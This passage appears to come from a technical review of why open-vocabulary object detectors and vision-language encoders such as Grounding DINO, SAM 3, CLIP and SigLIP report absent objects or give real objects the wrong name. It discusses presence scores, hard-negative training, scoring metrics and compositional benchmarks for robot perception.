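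Part of the difference comes from the method, because Thakur and Singhal didn't hold the false positive rate at a fixed low value. The choice of classes probably matters too. On the COCO-based POPE test, limiting the false positive rate to 0.01 lowers Grounding DINO's AP from 0.546 to 0.293. The model keeps far less of its AP on LVIS, although both sets use the same photographs. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to training on COCO, which they say taught the model to reject only those classes on those images. Their explanation requires that the version they tested was trained on COCO, and Ren and colleagues list a Swin-T version that was not.

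The POPE result points to the main rival explanation, that the cause is training rather than the softmax. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), a paper on prompts that contain negation, argues that models built to find a described object work on the assumption that the object exists, and so are poor at rejecting a description that fits nothing. Grounding DINO has this assumption built in for one of its tasks. When a prompt describes a single object, such as "the dog on the left", the model always returns the highest-scoring box, even if nothing in the image fits.

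Training on absent names has reduced the fault but not cured it, which suggests that training is not the only cause. *An Open and Comprehensive Pipeline for Unified Object Grounding and Detection* (2024), which introduced MM-Grounding DINO, added random names from other images during training and said that the model would then not predict absent objects. In the LVIS test, the model keeps a larger share of its AP than the original does, 19% against 9%, but its AP still falls from 0.407 to 0.076. Ren and colleagues also raised the proportion of absent names in training, but Ruis and colleagues easily found errors in the resulting models, including a red panda labelled "jenga blocks". Random names are a fairly weak form of this training. Later models train on absent names chosen to be confusing, or estimate separately whether the object is present.

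Ruis and colleagues need both explanations. The softmax forces absent words into the image features, and training on images that always contain a named object does not prepare the later layers for features in which every word is wrong. But adding sinks improves a finished model without retraining, which would be hard to explain if training were the only cause.

YOLO-World, which mixes some text into its image features but behaves like the late-interaction group, offers a useful test. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), which adapts the model for longer descriptions, gives the formula for the layer in question. It multiplies each image feature $\mathbf{x}$ by a gate

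$$g = \sigma\!\left(\max_j \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)$$

where $\mathbf{t}_j$ are the text features, $d$ is their length, $b$ is a learned offset and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike softmax weights, the gate doesn't have to share out a fixed total. With a best match of −3 and no offset it comes to about 0.05, so a patch that fits none of the words is simply turned down. The text also only scales the image features and never adds anything to them. If the softmax account is right, this kind of mixing should be fairly harmless, and the results for YOLO-World suggest that it is.

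Another possibility is that these models respond to anything prominent and the text has little effect. *Does it Really Count?* (2026) raises this possibility for related models that count the objects named in a prompt. Its test prompts the model on each image with every class in the dataset that is absent from that image, since a model that counts "cats" in a picture of cars is probably counting whatever is prominent. The detector results fit this explanation quite well, because false boxes are more numerous where there are more large objects and just as frequent for rare names as for common ones. But the explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't cover how the text affects the result, and the same detectors usually drop the tractor box once the prompt contains "grass".

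### The case for late interaction

Using a detector that doesn't blend text into the image would avoid the fault. Ruis and colleagues accept that this may be right for some uses, but they defend such blending, called early fusion, because it can handle descriptions and generalises better to unfamiliar combinations and settings. Ren and colleagues add that early fusion finds more objects.

The accuracy argument for early fusion has weakened. Fu and colleagues built WeDetect without any fusion layers, and its large version reaches an AP of 49.4 on LVIS, 7.4 points more than LLMDet. Shenghao Fu was also the lead author of LLMDet, so the baseline isn't a rival's badly tuned model. But WeDetect had a new training set of 15 million images with 330 million boxes, and the result doesn't show how an early-fusion model would do with the same data. Thakur and Singhal found that, for objects that were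 present and called by their standard names, Grounding DINO led OWLv2 by 83 to 79 on COCO but trailed it by 62 to 72 on LVIS.

Which detector suits a robot depends on how many false boxes the robot can tolerate. At a false-positive rate of 0.05, a robot that checks one frame per second for a single absent object gets about three false boxes a minute. At 0.01, it gets about one every hundred seconds. Successive frames look alike, so in practice the false boxes would come in runs. At the 0.05 rate, LLMDet Swin-B with sinks has an AP of 0.349, compared with 0.316 for OV-DINO. At 0.01, OV-DINO's AP of 0.274 is higher than that of every early-fusion model, with or without sinks. A robot that spends most of its time looking at rooms without the target needs the stricter setting, so late interaction looks like the better choice for plain requests such as "tomato".

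Detectors that use late interaction still hallucinate some objects. Thakur and Singhal ran OWL-ViT on 100 COCO images, prompting it only for classes absent from each image. At a low threshold of 0.10, it returned 66 boxes per 1,000 prompts, and 3.6% of the prompts produced at least one box. In 176 of the 2,799 combinations of an image and an absent class, some phrasings of the class name produced a false box and others did not.

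Requests that describe a relation, such as "the tomato left of the sink", remain the strongest reason to mix text and image. Even Fu and colleagues use a second model for these requests. Their detector, WeDetect, proposes boxes for everything in the image, and a multimodal language model then takes the request and the boxes and gives each box its own score between 0 and 1. Because the scores don't have to add up to one, the language model can in principle reject every box.

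## Models trained to judge whether an object is present

WeDetect relies on a second model to reject every box, but SAM 3, the segmenter Meta released in November 2025, can do this itself. Given a short noun phrase such as "tomato" or "striped cat", it returns a box, a mask and a score for each matching object, or an empty list if it finds none. To limit false detections of absent objects, the network computes a separate score for whether the object is anywhere in the image, and it is trained on a very large number of phrases for things that aren't there (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*).

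### One score for the image and one for each region

SAM 3 is an early-fusion model. Its image and text encoders run separately, but six layers of cross-attention then mix the prompt into the image features, so the word "tractor" can still affect the features of a golden retriever. SAM 3 also takes one phrase at a time, and prompting Grounding DINO that way led it to draw a box labeled "tractor" around the dog. Any protection against this error has to come from later in the network or from training.

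The next stage, the decoder, starts with 200 learned vectors called object queries, each of which produces one candidate region and a score. In earlier designs of this kind, every query has to both identify an object and locate it exactly. Carion and colleagues argue that these tasks conflict. Recognition benefits from the whole scene (a round red object on a snooker table is probably a ball), while a precise box depends on local details.

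They therefore added one more learned vector, the presence token, whose only output is the probability that the phrase fits something in the image. This presence score multiplies the score of every region:

$$p(\text{region } i \text{ matches}) = p(\text{region } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{object in image}) \times p(\text{object in image})$$

Suppose a robot sends the prompt "tomato" and the kitchen contains only an apple. The apple's region might score 0.8, because it would be the best candidate if the picture contained a tomato. Multiplying that by a presence score of 0.05 gives 0.04, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 removes the detection. In a picture with a real tomato, a region score of 0.9 and a presence score of 0.95 multiply to 0.86, which is above the threshold.

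Multiplying the scores can also hide real objects. A region score can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 0.5, any presence score below 0.5 removes every detection in the image. If a tomato is half hidden behind a kettle, its region might score 0.9 and the presence score might be 0.4. The product, 0.36, is below the threshold, so the planner gets an empty list.

The presence score can also be wrongly high, in which case the region scores probably offer limited protection against a false detection. The presence token is added for the last 5,000 or so training steps, after about 95,000 steps without it. During those last steps, images that lack the object are used to train only the presence score.

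On video, SAM 3 also checks whether its detector keeps finding each new object. It delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second, and tracks the object during that time. It adds a point for each frame in which the detector finds the object again and subtracts one for each frame in which it doesn't. If the total is negative, SAM 3 drops the object. This should remove a false detection that flickers on and off, but not one that persists, such as an apple mistaken for a tomato from every angle.

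### Training on names that almost fit

MM-Grounding DINO was trained on randomly chosen names of absent objects. Most of these are easy to reject because the named object usually looks nothing like what is in the image, such as "submarine" for a picture of a cat. Carion and colleagues instead collected hard negatives, which are phrases for absent objects that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly matched to something in the image.

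The process starts with a phrase that fits the picture, such as "gray Siamese cat". Software finds the matching entry in a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts from the public database Wikidata, and collects related entries such as "tabby cat", "Chihuahua" and "dog". A multimodal language model, Llama 4, suggests names of other things that look similar.

The current version of SAM 3 then runs on each suggested name. If it returns no mask, the name is too easy and software discards it. If it returns a mask that largely covers the Siamese cat, the name stays. The overlap is required because a suggested name may correctly describe something else in the picture, such as a real dog in a far corner. Human annotators, or a language model trained on their answers, then check that the named object is absent.

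This selection process mostly collects cases where a real, annotated object was given the wrong name. A false mask on a bare wall would fail the overlap test, so the process collects few examples of that error. Meta retrained SAM 3 more than a dozen times while gathering the data and collected new mistakes from each version.

The main human-checked training set has 146 million pairs of an image and a phrase, and the object is absent from the image in 88.5% of them. In a timing test on food and drink, an annotator starting from scratch took 71 seconds to check each absent phrase. The time fell to 30 seconds with suggested masks and a simpler yes-or-no task, and to 6 seconds when language models did most of the checking.

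The developers also used some phrases as negative examples for reasons other than the object's absence. These include slurs and judgements that no picture can support, such as "a smart person". A low presence score for such a phrase reflects Meta's choice about what the model should not match.

### Scoring presence and position separately

Carion and colleagues use a single threshold, as a robot does, instead of AP, which covers all thresholds. They discard every detection that scores 0.5 or less and compute two metrics from the rest.

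The first is a correlation that treats each prompt as a yes-or-no question about the whole image. Any mask counts as a yes, wherever it is. Let $H$ be the number of hits (the object is present and the model returned a mask), $M$ the misses, $A$ the false alarms and $R$ the correct rejections. The image-level Matthews correlation coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{HR - AM}{\sqrt{(H+A)(H+M)(R+A)(R+M)}}$$

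The correlation is 1 for a model that is always right, about 0 for a model that guesses, and −1 for a model that is always wrong. The percentage of correct answers would be misleading here. On SA-Co/Gold, the main part of the benchmark Meta built for SAM 3, the object is absent in 84.4% of the pairs, so a model that never returned a mask would be right 84.4% of the time. Its correlation would be 0 by the usual convention.

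The second number, positive micro F1, covers only prompts for objects that are present. With $T$ correct masks, $F$ false masks and $N$ missed objects, added up over all these prompts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T+F+N}$$

Above 0.5, the tomato detector in the earlier scoring example has two correct detections, one incorrect detection and two missed tomatoes, so its F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The benchmark averages F1 over the same ten IoU pass marks as COCO.

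The headline score, classification-gated F1 or cgF1, is 100 times the product of the two. Suppose two models each get 100 prompts for present objects and 100 for absent ones. Both score 0.65 on positive micro F1 and differ only in false alarms:

| Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Correlation | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 0.52 | 34 |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 0.85 | 55 |

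The correlation also depends on what share of the prompts are for absent objects. If the same two models kept their rates on a test where 84.4% of the prompts were for absent objects, their correlations would be 0.36 and 0.80, so scores from test sets with different shares aren't directly comparable.

One false mask on an image counts the same as ten, unlike in the background false positive rate. A mask on the wrong object still counts as a hit if the right object is somewhere in the image, although it lowers F1.

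### Hard negatives matter more than the presence token

Carion and colleagues trained smaller versions of SAM 3 for shorter periods to measure what each change contributes. None of the versions in the first comparison had the final training stage with the presence token. Only the number of hard negatives per image varied:

| Hard negatives per image | Correlation | F1 (%) | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
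| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The correlation rises by 0.24, and three quarters of that gain comes from the first five negatives. F1 barely changes, so the extra training makes the model better at rejecting absent objects but has little effect on mask quality.

In another set of runs, adding the presence token raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered F1 from 65.4 to 63.4. Overall, cgF1 rose 1.5 points, from 50.7 to 52.2. The two sets of runs used different settings, so this gain can't be compared exactly with the gain from the training data, but the training data clearly helped more.

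The SAM 3 result bears on the dispute about why early-fusion detectors hallucinate. SAM 3 mixes text into the image features with ordinary softmax attention, which, according to Ruis and colleagues, should force absent words into those features. Training with hard negatives still made the model much better at rejecting absent objects. The later layers can apparently learn to handle contaminated features if training includes enough of them, which makes the training explanation stronger than the results for MM-Grounding DINO suggested. However, the ablation doesn't compare early fusion with late interaction, so the softmax may still make the task harder than necessary.

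Carion and colleagues also compared ways of training the region scores. The usual practice, which pushes every region score down when the object is absent, gave a cgF1 of 52.2. Leaving the region scores out of training when the object is absent gave 54.0, and training the product of the region and presence scores directly gave 54.9. They kept the two scores separate anyway, because a user who knows that the object is present, for instance when counting apples in a crate, can then set the presence score to 1.

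### How SAM 3 compares with other detectors and with people

On SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3 has more than double the cgF1 of any other model in the paper. The table gives results for masks, so Meta's team used the original Segment Anything to turn the boxes from OWLv2, LLMDet and Grounding DINO into masks. DINO-X is a commercial detector available through an online service, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general multimodal language model from Google. Each figure is an average over seven sets of images, so the third column is only roughly the product of the first two.

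| Model | Correlation | F1 (%) | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| OWLv2, version partly trained on LVIS | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 | 21.3 |
| OWLv2 | 0.46 | 36.8 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 46.1 | 13.0 |
| LLMDet-L | 0.21 | 27.3 | 6.5 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 0.15 | 16.2 | 3.3 |

The object is absent in 84.4% of the prompts, so a correlation of 0.82 would result if, for example, a model detected the object in 90% of the prompts where it is present and falsely reported it in about 4% of those where it is absent. Many of the absent prompts are hard negatives, so the false alarm rate for ordinary absent names should be lower.

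The ranking of the older detectors fits what Ruis and colleagues found on LVIS. OWLv2, which uses late interaction, is well ahead of LLMDet and Grounding DINO, which use early fusion. It leads even though Meta's team gave those two 30 phrases at a time on this test, because they did much worse with one.

The benchmark probably overstates SAM 3's advantage over other detectors. Meta built both the model and the benchmark and released them together (Meta, *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects*, 2025). SAM 3's training data came from the same annotation process as the test data, and only about 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold are absent from its main training sets. The other detectors didn't have this training, and their confidence thresholds were tuned on LVIS and may not suit the new prompts.

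On LVIS, LLMDet-L nearly matches SAM 3, with a cgF1 of 39.3 for boxes against 40.6. On SA-Co/Gold, the scores are 6.8 and 55.7. LVIS uses fairly plain category names, whereas SA-Co/Gold has nearly 52,000 phrases, many of them chosen because they almost fit. A robot that only looks for tomatoes and mugs would therefore gain much less from SAM 3 than the headline comparison suggests. However, SAM 3's own earlier mistakes determined which phrases count as hard negatives in SA-Co/Gold, so the test targets its weaknesses more than its rivals'.

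The human score is also generous, because three annotators worked on each phrase for a present object and the score compares the two who agreed best. On a subset where all three annotations exist, choosing two annotators at random lowers the human score from 76.2 to 55.5. SAM 3 benefits from a similar rule, since each of its answers is scored against the annotation it matches best. Annotators sometimes disagree about whether the object is present at all, for example when they can't agree whether a vehicle is a "Jeep".

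SAM 3's correlation is closest to the human one in crowded scenes, at 0.90 against 0.94. It is furthest behind on two sets where a wrong phrase may differ from the right one in a detail. One set uses everyday but fairly specific names such as "Jeep" and "bunk bed", and SAM 3 scores 0.70 there, against 0.89 for people. The other changes a word in a true description, such as "pink rose" to "red rose", and SAM 3 scores 0.76, against 0.95 for people. Meta says the presence token helps to separate phrases such as "a player in white" and "a player in red". It may well help, but such pairs are still among the hardest for the model.

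### A language model as a second check

The language models that checked the training data can also check SAM 3's answers. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.2 for two multiple-choice tasks. In one, the model is given an image, a phrase and any boxes found so far, and judges whether any object matching the phrase still lacks a box. In the other, it is given a single mask and judges whether the mask is accurate and fits the phrase.

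The first task can also produce a presence score. If the model gets the image and the phrase but no boxes, the answer "nothing is missing" means the object is absent. Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence score with this score, which raised cgF1 from 54.0 to 61.2. They then used the second task to remove bad masks, which raised it to 62.3. Together, the two checks close 44% of the gap between SAM 3's score and the human score.

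The new presence score raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.86 and F1 from 65.9 to 70.8. F1 is computed only on images that contain the object, and the region scores had not changed, so the F1 gain must come from detections that SAM 3's own presence score had put on the wrong side of the threshold. At least some of these were probably real objects that SAM 3 missed because its presence score was too low, which would also explain why adding the presence token lowered F1 by two points in the ablation.

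The biggest improvement was on the altered descriptions, where the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.91. The picture contained the information needed to tell a pink rose from a red one, and a model trained only to judge presence used it better than SAM 3 did. Judging presence this way requires an extra run of a language model for each phrase and each mask, whereas SAM 3 alone takes about 30 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics processor.

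### What other groups have found

There is little independent evidence on absent objects. In the most direct test, reported in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) prompted SAM 3 with every class name on every aerial image. They then used the annotations to delete all detections of absent classes, as a perfect presence score would. This raised AP from 11.67 to 13.11 out of 100 on DIOR, a dataset with 20 classes, and from 11.85 to 12.70 on iSAID, the other dataset. In one photograph, the deleted detections were "airplane" boxes on windmills, whose blades look rather like wings from above.

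Dabaja and Celik conclude that missed objects are a much larger problem than false detections in these images. The low AP makes that plausible, but the test can't show that false detections are rare, because they kept every detection regardless of score and AP gives little weight to false boxes that rank below the correct ones. Counting the false boxes that score above 0.5 would be more useful to someone building a robot.

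*VIGIL* (2026), which presents a system for finding mistakes in AI-generated product pictures, includes a small manual check of 100 images. Every box from SAM 3 matched an annotated object of the right class in 52 images, and at least one box failed to match in 45. An unmatched box could be badly placed or wrongly named, so at most 45 images had a hallucinated object. Even so, 45 is high for a model that was given the names of the objects in the scene.

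Deliberately misleading images can also fool these models. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) gives an example in which a toy bird has tiger-like stripes and SAM 3 returns a mask for "toy tiger". A language model that used SAM 3 as a tool accepted the same mask. One example is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but hard-negative training is meant to prevent this kind of error, where an object closely resembles the one named in the prompt.

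The presence score can also reject things that are in the image. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that SAM 3's pixel-level features correctly locate camouflaged objects and structures such as edges, but the presence score suppresses the detections. The paper's alternative, UNVEIL, learns whether something is present separately from where it is, and scores highest on every task in a benchmark from the same paper. That makes it a rival to SAM 3 for these unusual prompts, but not clearly for ordinary ones such as "tomato". Meta released its own successor, SAM 3.1, in March 2026, mainly to speed up tracking of several objects at once.

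Presence scores for different names also aren't designed to be compared. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoCo-SAM3*, point out that SAM 3 learns from one phrase and its mask at a time, so the scores for different phrases have no common scale. In their example, the masks for "sofa" and "towel" cover some of the same pixels. The lack of a common scale may also explain a result from Dabaja and Celik. When they labelled aerial scenes with whichever of 30 names had the highest presence score, 37% of the labels were right, compared with 69% for a large version of CLIP, which learns by comparing captions with one another.

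To put the names on one scale, Chen and colleagues go back to a softmax. For each pixel, they compare the image features with all the candidate names and turn the similarities into shares $\pi_c$. The score of name $c$ is then

$$S_c = \log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} + \lambda \log \pi_c + z_c$$

where $P_c$ is SAM 3's mask probability at that pixel, $z_c$ is its presence score before conversion to a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. Each pixel gets the name with the highest total. Without a step like this, a robot that prompts SAM 3 for "tomato" and then for "apple" may get two good masks of the same fruit, and the higher score may belong to the wrong name.

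## Why a real object gets the wrong name

CLIP compares the names on a list with one another, so it avoids the overlapping labels that SAM 3 can produce from separate prompts. But if the right name isn't on the list, a wrong one can get nearly all the probability.

### Choosing from a list

Suppose a picture of a tomato has a similarity of 0.28 with "tomato", 0.26 with "apple" and 0.20 with "ball". As in the earlier CLIP example, the softmax gives "tomato" 88%. If "tomato" is deleted from the list, the softmax gives "apple" 99.8% for the same image.

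SigLIP, a later family of encoders from Google, scores each name on its own. It adds a learned offset $b$ to the scaled similarity and passes the result through a sigmoid, $\sigma(s\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t})+b)$. With a scale of 100 and an offset of −27 (chosen here for illustration), the same picture scores 0.73 for "tomato", 0.27 for "apple" and 0.001 for "ball". If "tomato" is not on the list, "apple" still scores 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. But a program that takes the highest-scoring name would still return "apple".

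Independent scores may also make it harder to choose between similar names. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, had several encoders sort 285 photographs of people into sitting, standing, and walking or running. With the shortest prompts, OpenAI's original CLIP got 71% right and SigLIP got 37%, barely better than guessing. Tang and Jacob attribute the difference to SigLIP's training, which scores each name separately and so leaves smaller gaps between the scores. This result deserves little weight because the test is tiny and a score so close to chance might come from a mistake in the set-up. *Auto-Comp* (2026), which tests how well encoders match properties to objects, found that SigLIP models consistently did better than CLIP models.

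The wording of the list also matters. In the posture test, MetaCLIP 2, Meta's retrained version of CLIP, scored 69% when prompted with bare labels and 55% with phrases such as "a person standing still and upright".

CLIP also gives some names too often across a set of images. Seol and colleagues estimate this preference from unlabelled pictures by adding up the probability each name receives, with more weight on confident predictions. They then subtract the logarithm of each name's share of the total from its score. If "apple" received 20% of the total and "tomato" 5%, the correction would raise "tomato" by about 1.4 relative to "apple", enough to overturn a 0.01 lead in similarity for "apple".

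This correction alone raised CLIP's average accuracy on ten datasets from 64.6% to 68.4%. It may not account for the whole gain, because the baseline figure comes from an earlier paper and Seol and colleagues also average each picture with its mirror image. The method could reduce accuracy in a kitchen that actually contains four times as many apples as tomatoes, since it would treat the apples' frequency as a bias.

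### Several names on one object

Open-vocabulary detectors often score each name separately, so a single tomato can get both a "tomato" box and an "apple" box. The usual clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, deletes a box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, but normally only if both have the same name. Both boxes therefore remain, and the planner receives a tomato and an apple when there is only a tomato.

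Standard software for average precision does little to reveal wrong names. Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues point out in *The devil is in the fine-grained details* that the software ignores a box with a wrong name if that name doesn't occur in the test, even when the box scores higher than the correct one on the same object. In their own tests, they let boxes with different names suppress one another, so only the highest-scoring name for each object remains.

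A robot's software can also choose the name with the highest score for an object, but this works only if the scores for different names are comparable. That is doubtful when the network processes the names in separate passes, as SAM 3 does, and as Grounding DINO does for long lists.

Different words for the same thing add to the conflict. (They can also make a detector miss the object altogether.) Chen and colleagues found that synonyms can activate different parts of an image in SAM 3. Whether "sofa" or "towel" wins a disputed patch may therefore depend on whether the prompt was "sofa" or "couch". Their remedy collects synonyms from a language model and combines them into one score for each name $c$ at each pixel:

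$$u_c = \log\sum_j \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{e}_{c,j}\cdot\mathbf{f}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the image feature at the pixel, $\mathbf{e}_{c,j}$ is the text vector of synonym $j$, and a small $\tau$ lets the best-matching synonym dominate. The softmax then uses these scores to compare the names.

Chen and colleagues report that the full method improves results on eight segmentation benchmarks without retraining. As a side effect, however, the formula gives a name with five equally good synonyms five times the share of a name that matches just as well but has only one wording. They also found that results depend on how many competing names enter the softmax and which ones, so the choice of list matters, as it does with CLIP.

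### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP was trained on batches of captioned images to score each image's own caption above the others in the batch. If one caption is "a red tomato in a blue bowl", the others probably describe weddings, trains and football matches, so the word "tomato" is enough to identify the right one. Hardly any batch also contains "a blue tomato in a red bowl", so training did little to teach CLIP which colour belongs to which object.

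Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues proposed this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), after finding that models of the time often responded to the words in a caption but not to their arrangement. Their benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 test cases on attributes, relations and word order. In the word-order part, a model must pick the true caption from a list that also contains four scrambled versions. One shuffles only the nouns and adjectives, and another shuffles everything else, as *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) describes.

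Comparing single words with single regions doesn't solve the problem by itself. A simple method of this kind finds the best-matching region for each word and adds up the similarities:

$$S = \sum_j \max_i\, \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_j$$

"Red tomato, blue bowl" and "blue tomato, red bowl" contain the same four words, so if each word has a fixed vector, the two totals are identical. *BindCLIP* (2026) identifies the same weakness. Both captions can match the same region at no cost, so the score measures whether things are present and not which property belongs to which object. (Real text encoders adjust each word's vector to its neighbours, which leaves some trace of the arrangement.)

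### Changing one thing at a time

*CompoSET* is the newest and best-controlled test of current encoders. Delisle and Perona (2026) used an image generator to make its 1,776 image pairs. Each pair shows the same scene with one difference, such as a metal tin that is red in one picture and blue in the other, and the captions differ in the same way. On average, only 8% of the pixels change. In several older benchmarks, about 97% of the pixels differed because the two pictures came from different scenes.

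With two images and two captions, there are four similarities. An encoder passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones:

$$\min\big(s(c_1,i_1),\,s(c_2,i_2)\big) > \max\big(s(c_1,i_2),\,s(c_2,i_1)\big)$$

Random scores would pass one time in six, because there are six ways to choose which two of the four come out on top. All 22 encoders in the test scored below that. These are the pass rates of five of them, with results on two older benchmarks that use the same rule:

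| Encoder | CompoSET | Winoground | BiVLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| CLIP B/32 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 47.2% |
| MetaCLIP 2 H/14 | 8.9% | 11.0% | 48.3% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 13.5% | 12.2% | 60.0% |
| DreamLIP B/16 | 13.7% | 11.5% | 53.9% |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 13.9% | 15.2% | 49.5% |

When an edit changed one object's colour, pass rates ranged from 17% to 52% across encoders. When an edit swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders passed at most 5.8% of the time. A swap leaves the same colours in both pictures, so an encoder can't pass just by detecting that something is red.

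DreamLIP was the exception, at 18.6% on swaps. It trains on each image with a detailed caption and several short parts of that caption, which may help it learn which property goes with which object.

We should expect scores near zero on swaps from an encoder that can't tell the two arrangements apart. If it gives one of the two captions a slightly higher score whatever the picture, it will choose that caption for both pictures and fail every time, with a pass rate of 0 instead of the 16.7% expected by chance. Delisle and Perona's own figures for another benchmark show such a bias, with CLIP B/32 picking "on" correctly 92% of the time but "under" only 22% of the time. The very low swap scores therefore don't establish their conclusion that encoders systematically prefer the wrong arrangement.

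CompoSET is also harder because its edits are small, which has little to do with arrangement. A scene contains about 20 objects on average, and CLIP summarises all of it in one vector, so a change to one tin may barely affect that vector. A robot that crops each detected object before sending it to CLIP avoids part of this problem. But the loss of detail in crowded scenes doesn't explain the difference between the two colour edits, because Delisle and Perona made both in the same scenes.

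A multimodal language model given each pair can do better than CLIP. On 200 of the cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 12% and 13%, so replacing CLIP with a language model is not a reliable fix by itself.

### Can the text alone give the answer?

Scores on some older benchmarks are hard to interpret because the captions themselves can reveal the answer. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that never saw the image could exploit differences between true and false captions. For example, a shuffled caption is usually ungrammatical, so a language model can often reject it from the text alone.

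This objection mostly weakens claims of improvement. If an encoder fails a test with an easy shortcut, the failure is still real, but if it improves after retraining, it may only have learned the shortcut. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that its retrained CLIP gained 21.9% on ARO's word-order test, 14.4% on relations and 5.8% on attributes. The gain was largest on the test where grammar helps most and smallest on the skill a robot needs to tell a red mug from a blue one.

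Many retraining methods add hard negatives, which in this case are captions with a swapped or replaced word. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), this often harms performance on natural data. CE-CLIP, which was trained this way, averages 58.4 over six attribute scores, compared with 66.8 for a basic SigLIP model.

Delisle and Perona go further and conclude that such training doesn't carry over to edited images. They point to NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with swapped words, which scores 7.0% on CompoSET, compared with 7.8% for a CLIP model. But that CLIP model divides images into smaller patches and was trained on different data. The CLIP model with the same architecture as NegCLIP scores 4.4%, so the training seems to have helped a little.

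Gandhi and colleagues also question whether arrangement is the main problem. They took captions describing objects, attributes and relations in 5,000 photographs, and split each caption into simple statements such as "There is a dark brown sofa." They could then test a model on the same false detail in the full caption and in the short statement. If arrangement were the only difficulty, the model should get all the short statements right and fail on the full caption.

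Models usually did worse on full captions than on short statements, but the gap varied widely. For captions with objects and attributes, it was 12.7 percentage points for SigLIP 2 and 0.9 for a model from Meta's Perception Encoder family, which also supplies SAM 3's encoder. CE-CLIP did 20.3 points better on full captions. Gandhi and colleagues think its training taught it to use the context, but it may have done better because it was trained on the same kind of task, choosing between a full caption and an altered one.

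In all seven of their models, each additional attribute in a caption lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.4 to 4.1 points. Delisle and Perona found a related effect with longer captions, where SigLIP 2's pass rate fell from 14.6% to 12.4% when the same edit was surrounded by words about the rest of the scene. A robot should therefore do better with "red mug" than with a full description of the mug and everything around it, as long as the kitchen has only one red mug.

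### Colours, materials and car models

All these results are for encoders that compare a whole image with a text. Bianchi and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, FG-OVD, tests whether detectors make similar mistakes about single objects. Human annotators recorded each object's colours, materials and parts. A language model turned each record into a caption, such as one for a lamp with a white plastic shade and a grey metal pipe. Software then made false captions by replacing attributes, so the pipe might become dark pink.

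For each object, the detector has to choose between the true caption and several false ones. In the "trivial" set, the false captions describe other objects. In the "hard" set, they differ from the true one in a single attribute. Four more sets each change only the colour, material, pattern or transparency. The table gives average precision out of 100. The first four rows are results from 2024, and the last two are from modified detectors from 2026 that were trained on FG-OVD's own training data.

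| Detector | Trivial | Hard | Colour | Material | Pattern | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT, large | 65.1 | 26.5 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 36.0 | 29.2 |
| OWLv2, large | 63.2 | 25.4 | 53.3 | 36.9 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| Detic | 69.7 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 28.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 16.6 | 41.0 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| Grounding DINO with DSAA | 63.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 46.5 | 63.0 |
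| SL-Ground, fine-tuned | 71.8 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 51.0 |

The original detectors lose more than half their score between the trivial and hard sets. Detic does best on the trivial set and worst on the hard one. It also had the best score of the group on rare LVIS categories, so a good result on a standard benchmark says little about whether a detector can tell a red mug from a blue one. (The hard set offers five false captions and the attribute sets only two, which is partly why the scores on the right are higher.)

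Feng and colleagues conclude that colour and material are generally easier than pattern and transparency, probably because captions mention them more often. The table mostly supports this, although Detic does worst on colour. Some errors are also forgivable. For example, FG-OVD counts "transparent" and "translucent" as different answers for a drinking glass, and people might not agree on which is right.

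Bianchi and colleagues ran Grounding DINO on one caption at a time and merged the results, because the model sometimes split long captions in the wrong place. This put it at a particular disadvantage, since its score also reflects the problem of comparing results from separate prompts.

An experiment by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DSAA*, shows how such an error can arise. Given a picture of a black dog, Grounding DINO detected both a "black dog" and a "black object". It also detected a "green dog" with high confidence, but not a "green object". The model evidently had some information about the dog's colour, but the word "dog" overrode it.

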